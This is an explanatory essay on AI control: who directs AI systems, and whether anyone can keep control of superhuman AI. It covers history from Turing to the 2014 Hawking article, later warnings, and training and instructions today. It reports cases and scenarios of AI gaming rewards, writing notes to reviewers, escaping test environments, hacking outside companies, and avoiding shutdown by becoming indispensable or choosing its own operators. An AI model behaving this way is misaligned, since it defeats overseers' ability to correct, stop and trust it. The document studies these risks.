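# Short-term control and long-term controllability of advanced AI

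## What it means to control an AI system, now and permanently

The control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a topic in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It covers which person, company or government decides what a given system does, and whether anyone can direct the system and continue to do so once AI systems have become more capable than the people in charge of them. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised both questions in a 2014 article for the British newspaper The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that AI's short-term impact "depends on who controls it", while its long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

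It is usually possible to say concretely who controls an existing AI system. An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In this practical sense, a system's owner is whoever has the means to direct it, whether that is its developer, the operator who runs it for customers, or a state with power over either of them. Short-term control is the power these owners have over a system that still responds to direction. If thieves copy a company's weights, the stolen copy responds to them as readily as the original responds to the company. The theft gives short-term control to a second owner but doesn't change whether the model takes direction.

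Long-term controllability is whether any human or group could keep directing, correcting or stopping AI systems after those systems surpass human abilities. The hardest case is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) suggests that such systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people and keep track of far more information at once. No existing system is superintelligent, so the evidence about controlling such a system is indirect. The terms "short-term" and "long-term" are also imprecise about timing, because long-term controllability becomes an issue whenever systems are capable enough, and short-term control is still needed after that.

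### The two questions in a worked example

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, has an exact version of the distinction. Take a system with two quantities that change over time, x₁ and x₂, and a single lever, u, that someone can push up or down at will. Engineers write it as

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x is the vector of the two quantities and x′ is its rate of change. The matrix A describes how the system changes on its own, and B describes which quantities the lever acts on. The system is controllable if some sequence of pushes can take it from any starting state to any other state in finite time. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a test for this, using the matrix [B, AB], whose columns are B and the product AB. A system with two quantities is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank 2, meaning that its two columns are linearly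 independent.

Let A = diag(1, 2), so that without input x₁ grows at a rate equal to its own size and x₂ at twice its own size. Let B = (1, 0), so that the lever acts only on x₁. Then AB is also (1, 0), so the matrix [B AB] has two identical columns and rank 1. The lever cannot affect x₂ because the second equation, x₂′ = 2x₂, does not contain u. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it reaches about 220 after five units of time, no matter who holds the lever or how they use it.

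If the lever instead acts on both quantities, then B = (1, 1) and AB = (1, 2). These columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and whoever holds u can steer the whole system. Who holds u corresponds to the first of the 2014 questions, and the rank corresponds to the second. Passing the lever to someone else, or fighting over it, does not change the rank.

A lever that acts on every quantity can still fail to give full control. If B stays at (1, 1) but both quantities grow at the same rate, so that A = diag(1, 1), the rank drops back to 1. The lever now changes both quantities by the same amount, so it can't affect the gap between them, which keeps growing.

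Even a rank of 2 has two limits that matter for permanent control. First, it means that the holder can reach any state, but not necessarily stay there. To hold both quantities of the controllable system still, u would have to equal both −x₁ and −2x₂, which is possible only where x₁ is twice x₂. Second, the test assumes a lever of unlimited strength. If u is restricted to values between −1 and 1, no push can bring x₂ back once it has passed ½, because its own growth exceeds anything the lever can subtract.

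On the other hand, a quantity that nobody can steer may be harmless. In the earlier example, where the lever acts only on x₁, changing the 2 in A to −2 leaves the rank at 1, but x₂ then shrinks towards zero on its own. The hope behind alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what the relevant people want, is roughly similar. An aligned system might do no harm even with nobody steering it.

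None of this is evidence about AI. The example works because the engineer knows A and B, the equations are linear, and x₂ has no strategy. Nobody can write down the corresponding matrices for a large AI model at work in an economy, and its responses to instructions are not linear. A capable system might also predict what its operator will do and act to make the controls useless, which a variable in a growth equation cannot do. *Out of Control* (2025) nevertheless argues that alignment research needs formal control theory. It sorts the available controls into layers, from hardware power settings through the operating system and training software to the model's architecture. These layers are a sensible inventory of B, but A is still missing.

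### What being in control requires

The lever example also assumes that someone has a target in mind. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that the literature discusses loss of control at length without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which makes setting the target part of control. The outcome must not be inevitable, so wanting the sun to rise does not amount to controlling it. Luck does not count either, so someone who wins the lottery once does not control the lottery.

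They list four requirements, most of which a thermostat can illustrate. An office manager who wants to keep a building within two degrees of 20°C must be able to choose that goal, and to choose another when it fails or stops making sense. She also needs a working control loop, in which a thermometer repeatedly senses the temperature, a thermostat decides how to respond and a heater intervenes. The loop needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough different responses for the different disturbances it faces. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this condition, as does a thermometer that takes one reading a year.

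Chin and colleagues add a refinement that matters for AI, which is that only the variety a system will actually use counts. A powerful heater still leaves the office cold in the blizzard if its owner has configured it never to run at full power. Likewise, an emergency stop would not help if staff had the authority to use it but would never dare to.

The remaining requirement is that the parts of the system work toward compatible ends, which gets difficult once some parts have goals of their own. A delivery company controls its trucks indirectly, by setting routes, rules and bonuses so that drivers who pursue their own interests also deliver the parcels. As an example of AI failing this requirement, Chin and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which issued discounts against company policy.

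Control in this sense is always held by a particular party over goals at a particular level, so whether a model is under control depends on who is meant to control it and which goals are meant. A software company that lets AI agents write its code has given up many small operational decisions but may still decide what to build. One party's control can also come at another's expense. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) points out that a model that faithfully pursues its developer's aims may give its users less control, since it will refuse some of their instructions.

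Some social theorists would reject the attempt to define control. Chin and colleagues discuss one such view, held by Watson and Brezovec, that outsiders can disturb a complex system such as a political order but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives these critics recommend, observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, already count as control in the broad sense. That seems right, though it shows how much the broad sense includes. A more serious worry is that the definition leaves "attainable" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goals. People who limited their goals to what a powerful AI system allowed could still set and achieve goals without difficulty. Chin and colleagues do count losing the ability to set goals in one domain as a partial loss of control, but it is hard to see how their test would detect a gradual narrowing of goals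 that nobody noticed.

### Control over the machine itself

Most writing on AI safety has a narrower subject, control over the AI system. In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, counts human control as meaningful only if it has five properties:

- comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why;
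- goal modification: they can change what it pursues;
- behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it stays within;
- decision override: they can reverse a particular decision;
- emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

The other properties depend on comprehensibility. Someone who cannot follow what a system is doing may have a working override but not know when to use it.

Official definitions of loss of control are less detailed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which covers much of Aguirre's list but leaves out understanding. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes systems that operate outside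 anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If a company could not shut down a model for an hour and then succeeded, the event would fit the European definition but not the report's. A stolen model that obeys the thieves is a security disaster, but it doesn't fit the report's definition either, because the thieves control it.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "control" even more narrowly. It separates control from comprehension and instruction, and reserves the word mainly for what people can do when those two have failed. The clearest case is shutting the system down, because that overrides every other instruction. This usage helpfully directs attention to failures, since a model's record of following instructions well provides little information about whether anyone could recover the situation if it stopped following them.

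All of these abilities would be easy to secure if the AI were never switched on, so statements of the problem usually include a second aim, which is to benefit from the AI. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith requires both avoiding a loss of control and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, similarly says that humanity should remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He doubts that this is possible, for mathematical reasons.

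The more immediately useful part of *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) is its scale of how much a person leaves to the machine. The paper illustrates the scale with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What it supplies by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | Almost nothing |
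| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | Common sense |
| Aligned | Drives to the first rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet | A model of the passenger's intentions |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good | The goal itself |

Few people would want the first car, because literal obedience is dangerous on a highway and impossible for some orders, such as "disobey me". Each step away from literal obedience gives up some control in exchange for safety or convenience, and by the last row the car is in charge. Uuk and colleagues place loss of control in the middle of the scale, where a developer expects the system to interpret commands sensibly but can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does.

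Not all the discretion that the passenger gives up goes to the car. The car's common sense comes chiefly from the company that trained it, and a company could train a car to favour rest stops that pay it. Under implicit or aligned control, then, part of what looks like the car's judgement is the company's indirect short-term control. The issue moves from the first of the 2014 questions, who controls the AI, to the second, whether it can be controlled at all, only when the company can no longer predict or change the car's interpretations either.

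The scale also shows why alignment differs from control. The car at the gym may be well-meaning and even correct. *separating the control problem from the alignment problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that tools for controlling AI will probably be useless once systems have far surpassed humanity, so people may have to accept aligned systems that they can't really control.

Researchers disagree about how closely alignment and control are linked. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control, since a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. They do not consider it necessary, because good enough safety measures might control an unaligned system, but they add that researchers dispute whether any measures are good enough for highly capable systems. Aguirre argues that alignment is not sufficient, because even a perfectly aligned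 superintelligence would so exceed humans in speed, complexity and depth of thought that human control would be either impossible or meaningless.

Part of this disagreement is about what "the developers' intentions" means. A system that perfectly follows those intentions will try to preserve the developers' ability to correct it if they intend to stay in charge. If they intend only good results, it may deliver them while nobody can follow or change what it does. Aguirre's point about speed remains even after that ambiguity is resolved, and alignment does little to answer it, because a system that sincerely wants to explain itself must still do so to someone who thinks far more slowly.

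### Controlling AI and controlling human affairs

Control over machines is mostly a means to other things, such as a reliable food supply, a livelihood, courts that work and a say in government. Chin and colleagues observe that discussions of AI often imply that people who lose control of the machines will lose control of these things too, without explaining how. Loss of control therefore covers two conditions that can occur independently. People may no longer be able to direct, correct or stop AI systems, or AI systems may leave people unable to reach their own goals.

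Courts provide a small example of how people can lose control of human affairs while keeping control of AI systems. Chin and colleagues describe courts swamped with fake evidence that people generate with AI. Every system involved does what its user asks. The courts still lose some of their ability to establish what happened, because there are more fakes than anyone can check, but no AI system gains the control that people lose.

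On a larger scale, the same pattern is called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence by delegating to AI step by step, without a sudden takeover. Zvi argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that this could happen even if every AI system were aligned with its own user and developer, because people would voluntarily give the systems more and more power. The International AI Safety Report, as Uuk and colleagues summarise it, calls this kind of process passive loss of control, in which competition and trust lead people to hand over decisions that then become too complex or opaque for them to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight.

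Delegating work to an AI system can make its off switch unusable in practice, even if the switch works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. *Human Control* (2023) reaches a related result through formal analysis. It calls a person vigilant if they request shutdown whenever it is needed. An agent that keeps its overseer vigilant and obeys every shutdown order can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant overseer then has no reason to give the order. Such an agent would pass a test of emergency shutdown, even though its overseers could hardly shut it down without serious losses.

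The reverse case, in which people lose control of a machine but keep control of their affairs, is easy to find at low stakes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, grades losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to end. The mildest grade, "deviation", would include a program that stops following its operator's directions and wastes some computing time before someone deletes it. Chin and colleagues go further and allow that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without direct control over AI systems at all.

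The comparison with weather fits some AI systems better than others. A superintelligent system with its own aims could compete for the farmland and adjust to the farmer's plans, which weather cannot do. Human goals would then succeed only where they did not get in the system's way. For chatbots and forged documents, control of AI is clearly separate from control of human affairs. The more capable and independent the system, the harder it is to see how people could lose control of it and still control their own affairs, unless it happened to want what they want.

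## How physicists brought the question to the public

People had worried about machines escaping human control for about 150 years before Hawking and his co-authors wrote about it in 2014. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins a timeline of the idea with the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would eventually rule the world and urged people to destroy them all. In the twentieth century, several mathematicians worked out more specific reasons for the worry. The 2014 article named two of them and borrowed their ideas.

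### What earlier writers claimed about control

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon overtake people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and that people should expect them at some stage "to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from the same year, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even then humanity would feel greatly humbled. Turing did not explain in either remark how people would lose control, or what would keep the off switch working.

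Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), offered an explanation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from the slowness of human reactions. A driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can stop. At 30 metres per second, someone who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake. The operator of a machine that acts faster than people can follow is in the same position, even if the machine is less intelligent than he is. Even with a working brake, the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

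If operators can't intervene in time, the outcome depends largely on what they asked for at the start. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production, he has six months' worth of bottles that nobody will buy, and he goes bankrupt. A military machine that learned from war games could fail in the same way with worse results, winning on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

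Wiener's most ambitious claim was that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A slaveholder wants both in a slave, he wrote, but clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. That history is conjecture, but he had firmer evidence from checkers (draughts) programs, which learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener concluded that such machines had escaped the completely effective control of their makers. The escape was limited, because a programmer who could no longer foresee or beat the program's moves could still end the game.

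The physicists would later cite an argument by Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In a paper usually dated to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

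An intelligence explosion doesn't quite follow from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, then after 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as capable as the first. But if each improvement is only half as large as the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the machines keep improving but never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's definition fits both cases, and only research into how hard it is to improve such machines could show which is closer to the truth.

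Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is somewhat circular, since a machine that tells people how to control it is already cooperating. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, says that writers who quote the passage often leave the condition out. Writers also usually omit the opening sentence of Good's paper, in which he claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. A close friend told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

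By 1970 Good was explaining why turning off the power might not work, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest that they receive good salaries, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. The switch would still work, but the people who might have used it would be gone. Good advised people to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

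Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, was the most pessimistic of these writers about control. He made "singularity" a common name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequence, which was that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

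Vinge then attacked two safeguards that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, physical confinement and built-in rules. He argued against confinement by imagining a person locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Each minute for the keepers gives the prisoner almost two years to devise "helpful advice" that would also set him free. The example is persuasive about the prisoner's advantage in time, but he still knows only what the keepers let in, and two years of thought may not make up for that.

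Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous versions without them. If he was right, rivalry between owners could determine whether anyone stays in control. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, but said it might never arrive if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed.

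### The argument of 2014

The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher, prompted the physicists' article. It opened with a warning not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The article first appeared in the Huffington Post, an American news site. Wei quoted it on his blog in *We should take Skynet seriously* on 22 April 2014, and The Independent published the version by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) on 1 May. The passages Wei copied differ only slightly from the British version. In the earlier text, the authors wrote that everyone should ask what to do about AI, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", a phrase missing from The Independent's version.

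Russell, the only computer scientist among the four authors, was an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, as were Hawking and Tegmark. CSER's *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines* and the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) both mentioned this connection when they publicised the article, but the biographical notes in The Independent did not. The authors named CSER as one of four institutes that were exceptions to a general neglect of the subject. They were therefore in part recommending their own organisations, though that doesn't make the claim of neglect false.

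They arranged the dangers by how far off each seemed. In the near term, armed forces were considering weapons that could choose and eliminate targets by themselves, and the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. For the medium term, they followed the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in expecting AI to bring great wealth and great economic dislocation. Both dangers arise with systems that do what their owners want.

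For the more distant future they relied on physics, arguing that the particles in a human brain perform computations and that no physical law prevents other arrangements of particles from performing more advanced ones. Physicists can claim the most authority on this part of the article, but not all of them agreed with it. Vinge had already mentioned the arguments against machine minds made by Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who collaborated with Hawking. The claim is also weak, because it shows only that such arrangements are possible, not that anyone will build them.

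The article drew on Good and Vinge to make the possibility seem more urgent. According to the article, machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, and might then outsmart financial markets, invent more than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. The sentence about who controls AI, and whether anyone can, directly follows this list.

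The authors did not really argue for the second half of that sentence. Readers had to infer from the list that such a system would be beyond control, presumably because people rely on money, inventions, leaders and weapons to control anything. Wiener's point about knowing when to intervene and Good's account of how an off switch can stop mattering would each have supplied part of the argument, but neither appears in the article.

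The article compared the prospect of advanced AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply that the aliens should call when they arrived and that the lights would be left on, yet the article said this was more or less how the world was treating AI. The comparison works well as a point about timing, since nobody needs an exact arrival date to see that preparations should start. It works less well for control, because aliens would arrive with their own purposes whatever anyone on Earth did, whereas AI developers decide whether to build a system and have at least some influence over what it pursues.

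The article said that little serious research on these questions was under way outside a few non-profit institutes. Its only request was that everyone ask what they could do to improve the chances of a good outcome. It proposed no ban on superintelligence and no pause in AI research. Compared with the earlier writers, it added little to the theory of control. It contributed the appeal to physical law and a sentence that described both the owner's power and the limits of that power, and it reached a larger audience than Wiener had in the journal *Science*.

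### The open letter and Hawking's last book

The article's influence is clearest in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, one of the four institutes the article had named. The institute circulated the letter at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, on the first weekend of 2015 and made it public on 12 January. One sentence is nearly the same in both texts. It calls the potential benefits of AI huge because everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence and nobody can predict what people might achieve when AI magnifies it. The article then says that eradicating war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. The letter's drafters dropped war and wrote only that eradicating disease and poverty was "not unfathomable".

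The more careful wording suited Tegmark's aim of finding common ground between people who considered superintelligence a threat to human existence and people such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided media coverage of the risks was harming the field's reputation. More than 150 people signed the letter at first, among them Hawking, Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Etzioni also signed, so a signature indicates support for research into AI's benefits and pitfalls, not necessarily a belief that AI might end humanity.

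The letter came with a twelve-page list of research priorities by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, which turned the article's general worry into specific research problems. They divided the problems into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that the specification was a good one. Wiener's bottle factory would pass verification but fail validity, because it follows its program exactly and the program is a bad idea. They defined control as the ability to fix a system after building it wrongly. Whether a system can be fixed is easier to study than whether AI "can be controlled at all", because engineers can examine one system at a time. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark judged that existing tools, such as reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards), were inadequate for controlling superintelligent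 systems.

The effect of the newspaper article itself is harder to determine. The shared sentence, and the involvement of Hawking, Russell and Tegmark in both, show that the article and the letter belonged to the same effort, but not that the article persuaded anyone. Many signatories worked on AI and could have formed their views without reading Hawking in a newspaper. The organisers can more safely take credit for the letter and its research agenda, because they wrote both and asked people to sign. AI progressed rapidly in the following decade, but nothing in this sequence suggests that the warnings caused that progress.

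Hawking kept returning to the subject until his death in March 2018. His colleagues, family and estate completed his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, from his archive of essays, lectures and speeches, and it appeared that October. Its chapter on whether AI will outsmart people repeats the 2014 warning that dismissing the idea could be humanity's worst mistake, and adds that AI could develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours. That addition shifts the emphasis from control towards alignment, because a conflict of wills is dangerous only to the extent that the weaker side can't get its way. The book as a whole is less gloomy. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser, who reviewed it, thought Hawking expected people to develop a positive relationship with intelligent machines.

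### Two objections, and how they look now

The journalist Andrew Leonard attacked the 2014 article in the online magazine Salon, and the engineering magazine Electronic Design quotes him at length in *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. Leonard wrote that runaway AI was one of the oldest themes in science fiction and that the warning was notable only because it came from Hawking. Hawking's involvement plausibly explains the publicity. The Independent began its headline with his name, although he was one of four authors, and Electronic Design did the same.

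How much Hawking's fame should count against the argument depends on the claim. He was well qualified to say what physical law permits, but he had no special knowledge of how fast machines might improve themselves or whether people could control them. For those matters the article relied on Good, Vinge and Russell, the co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A reader in 2014 could sensibly have given Russell's signature much more weight than Hawking's on these questions. But Russell was only one researcher, and his signature didn't make the article a statement of what his field believed.

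The objection has become much weaker since then, because prominent AI researchers now give similar warnings. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies current AI systems and who has a Nobel Prize in physics. According to Common Dreams, a progressive campaigning news site, Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. But experts still disagree. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in a September 2026 CBS News article, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Someone who accepts the 2014 warning because experts now repeat it would still have to explain why Mitchell is wrong.

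Leonard also thought the concern was premature. He argued that self-driving cars and digital assistants such as Siri came from cheap sensors and fast data processing, and that researchers were hardly closer to real machine intelligence than they had been 20 years earlier. They had only become better at using brute computing power and "big data-enabled pattern matching". The machines weren't thinking, he said, and were "still just doing what they're told to do".

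The outcomes of earlier predictions gave him some support. Good had thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. Vinge predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 has not passed.

Leonard's reasons have held up less well than his doubts about dates. Computing power and pattern matching turned out to be enough for systems far more general than anything available in 2014. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, an interview from autumn 2025, Tegmark described AI as better than people at speaking 200 languages and extremely good at mathematics, though still well below human level at some other tasks. Good had seen this possibility early. Barrat recounts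 that Good came to think neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine after IBM asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple visual patterns.

It was never very reassuring that machines do what people tell them. The bottle factory, for example, ruins its owner by following instructions. Wiener had attacked almost the same belief in 1960, when he described a public convinced that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. Electronic Design replied to Leonard in a similar way, suggesting that a complex system with a programmed motive such as "maximize return on investment" could produce unpredictable and harmful results without being self-aware. By 2026, a system had also gone beyond its instructions. CBS News reports that an AI model OpenAI was testing went rogue and hacked another AI company,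 Hugging Face. The incident is a long way from superintelligence, but it does not fit Leonard's description.

Whether the warning came too early also depends on how long the research would take, which neither side knew. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. Counted from September 2026, that is 13 to 22 years after the 2014 article. If learning to control such a system takes 20 years, the article came barely early enough for the end of that range and too late for the beginning. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects human-level AI to take years, if not decades, which would leave more time. Even a critic who accepted West's forecast would have no good reason to wait without also knowing that the research would be quick.

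### From research to prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, led by Tegmark, asked for much more than the physicists had in 2014. Hinton, several other Nobel laureates and celebrities signed its statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until experts reach a consensus that it can be built safely. Tegmark told The World that the public should also have a say, because such a big decision should not belong to "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco".

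In the same interview Tegmark returned to the alien comparison. In the 2014 version, the aliens were already on their way and people had to work out how to prepare. In 2025 he compared building superintelligence to letting aliens invade, which makes their arrival a choice that people can refuse. This fixes the main weakness of the original comparison. He also cited Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control, but left out Turing's idea that people might turn off the power. When asked about pulling the plug, Tegmark said it would be as useless as trying to unplug a heat-seeking missile fired at one's aeroplane.

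Vinge argued that prohibiting advanced automation would merely ensure that someone else got it first, because its economic and military advantages were so compelling. Tegmark counters with the example of human cloning, which could have been very profitable but which society stigmatised and then banned. Cloning shows that a profitable technology doesn't always spread, but it is a fairly easy case, because a country that gives up cloning people loses little to a rival that doesn't. Vinge's claim was about technologies that give their owners an advantage over rivals, and AI resembles those more closely.

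By September 2026, warnings were coming from inside the AI companies. CBS News reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher who had not resigned, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Tegmark told CBS he thought the probability that people would lose control in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if the world allowed a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. Someone who accepted his figure but thought such a race unlikely could still put the overall risk fairly low. Both figures are personal judgements, and they can't be averaged or compared directly because they refer to different outcomes and periods.

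Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, came closest to restating the 2014 sentence. He wrote that the companies could not even align or control their current systems, and that if they did succeed with superintelligence, they would have created the most intense concentration of power in history, in the hands of "a tiny handful of people". On this view, solving long-term controllability makes the question of short-term control more pressing, because whoever owns an obedient superintelligence has little need for anyone else's consent.

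In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity could lose control of it or of AI that improves itself without constraint. Common Dreams quotes him as opposing any "handover" of society to AI and wanting the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. His forecast carries some weight because he knows what Meta is building, but he also has a commercial interest in people believing that the product will be extraordinarily powerful. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked governments to make it do so.

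These later warnings have had some visible political effect. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is sponsoring a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, cited Hinton to support his case. There is no comparable evidence that Hawking's article influenced the bill, though it may have made the subject more familiar.

Physicists remain divided. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to the November debate by denying any risk of superintelligence coming. She wrote that the danger was the "technofascists", not the software. Her training gives her no more authority on whether superintelligence is coming than Hawking's gave him. But her claim about the people who control AI could be true whether or not superintelligence arrives.

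## How owners control AI systems today

The owner of an AI system has five main ways to direct it. Different people control them, and some take effect much faster than others. The speeds in the table are approximate.

| Means of control | Who usually holds it | What it changes | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objectives and data | The developer's research staff | The model's lasting tendencies | Days to months |
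| Written rules and instructions | The developer, and any operator who builds a product on the model | How the model behaves in a product or conversation | Minutes for instructions, much longer for rules that require training |
| Permissions and access | The developer, the operator and whoever runs the computers | What the model can reach and who can use it | Seconds to weeks |
| Model weights and computing power | Anyone with a copy and enough computers | Whether the model runs, and for whom | At once on the holder's own machines, never on anyone else's |
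| Pausing or withdrawing a model | The company's leaders, sometimes under legal pressure | Whether training or public use continues | Hours to stop, often weeks to resume |

### Training objectives and data

Developers have their deepest influence over a model through training, which produces its weights. In reinforcement learning, software or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer chooses the tasks and the scoring rules. But because a score is only a proxy for good work, a model can learn to score highly without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

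In February 2026, Anthropic staff found a mild problem in Mythos Preview, a model they were still training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to weights saved before these habits appeared, and changed the tasks. This kind of correction doesn't need the model's cooperation, but someone has to notice the problem early, because discarding three months of training would be far more expensive than discarding three days.

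By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. Anthropic could remove faulty tasks, but its staff didn't always know which ones were faulty.

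To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment, attack outside companies and tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The experiment shows that the choice of training tasks can drastically change a model's conduct, though not how often normal training goes this wrong, because Anthropic chose only faulty tasks.

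Developers find out what training has done mainly by testing the model, and tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but a million runs in everyday use would produce about 100 failures. After its models broke into outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

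OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published more encouraging results. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But six days after publishing the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

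### Rules and instructions

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are long public documents that the companies train their models to follow, so an amendment may take months to have its full effect. A system prompt, which is text that the developer or operator places before the user's messages, works much faster. The model processes it afresh in every conversation, so editing it can affect the next reply without changing the weights.

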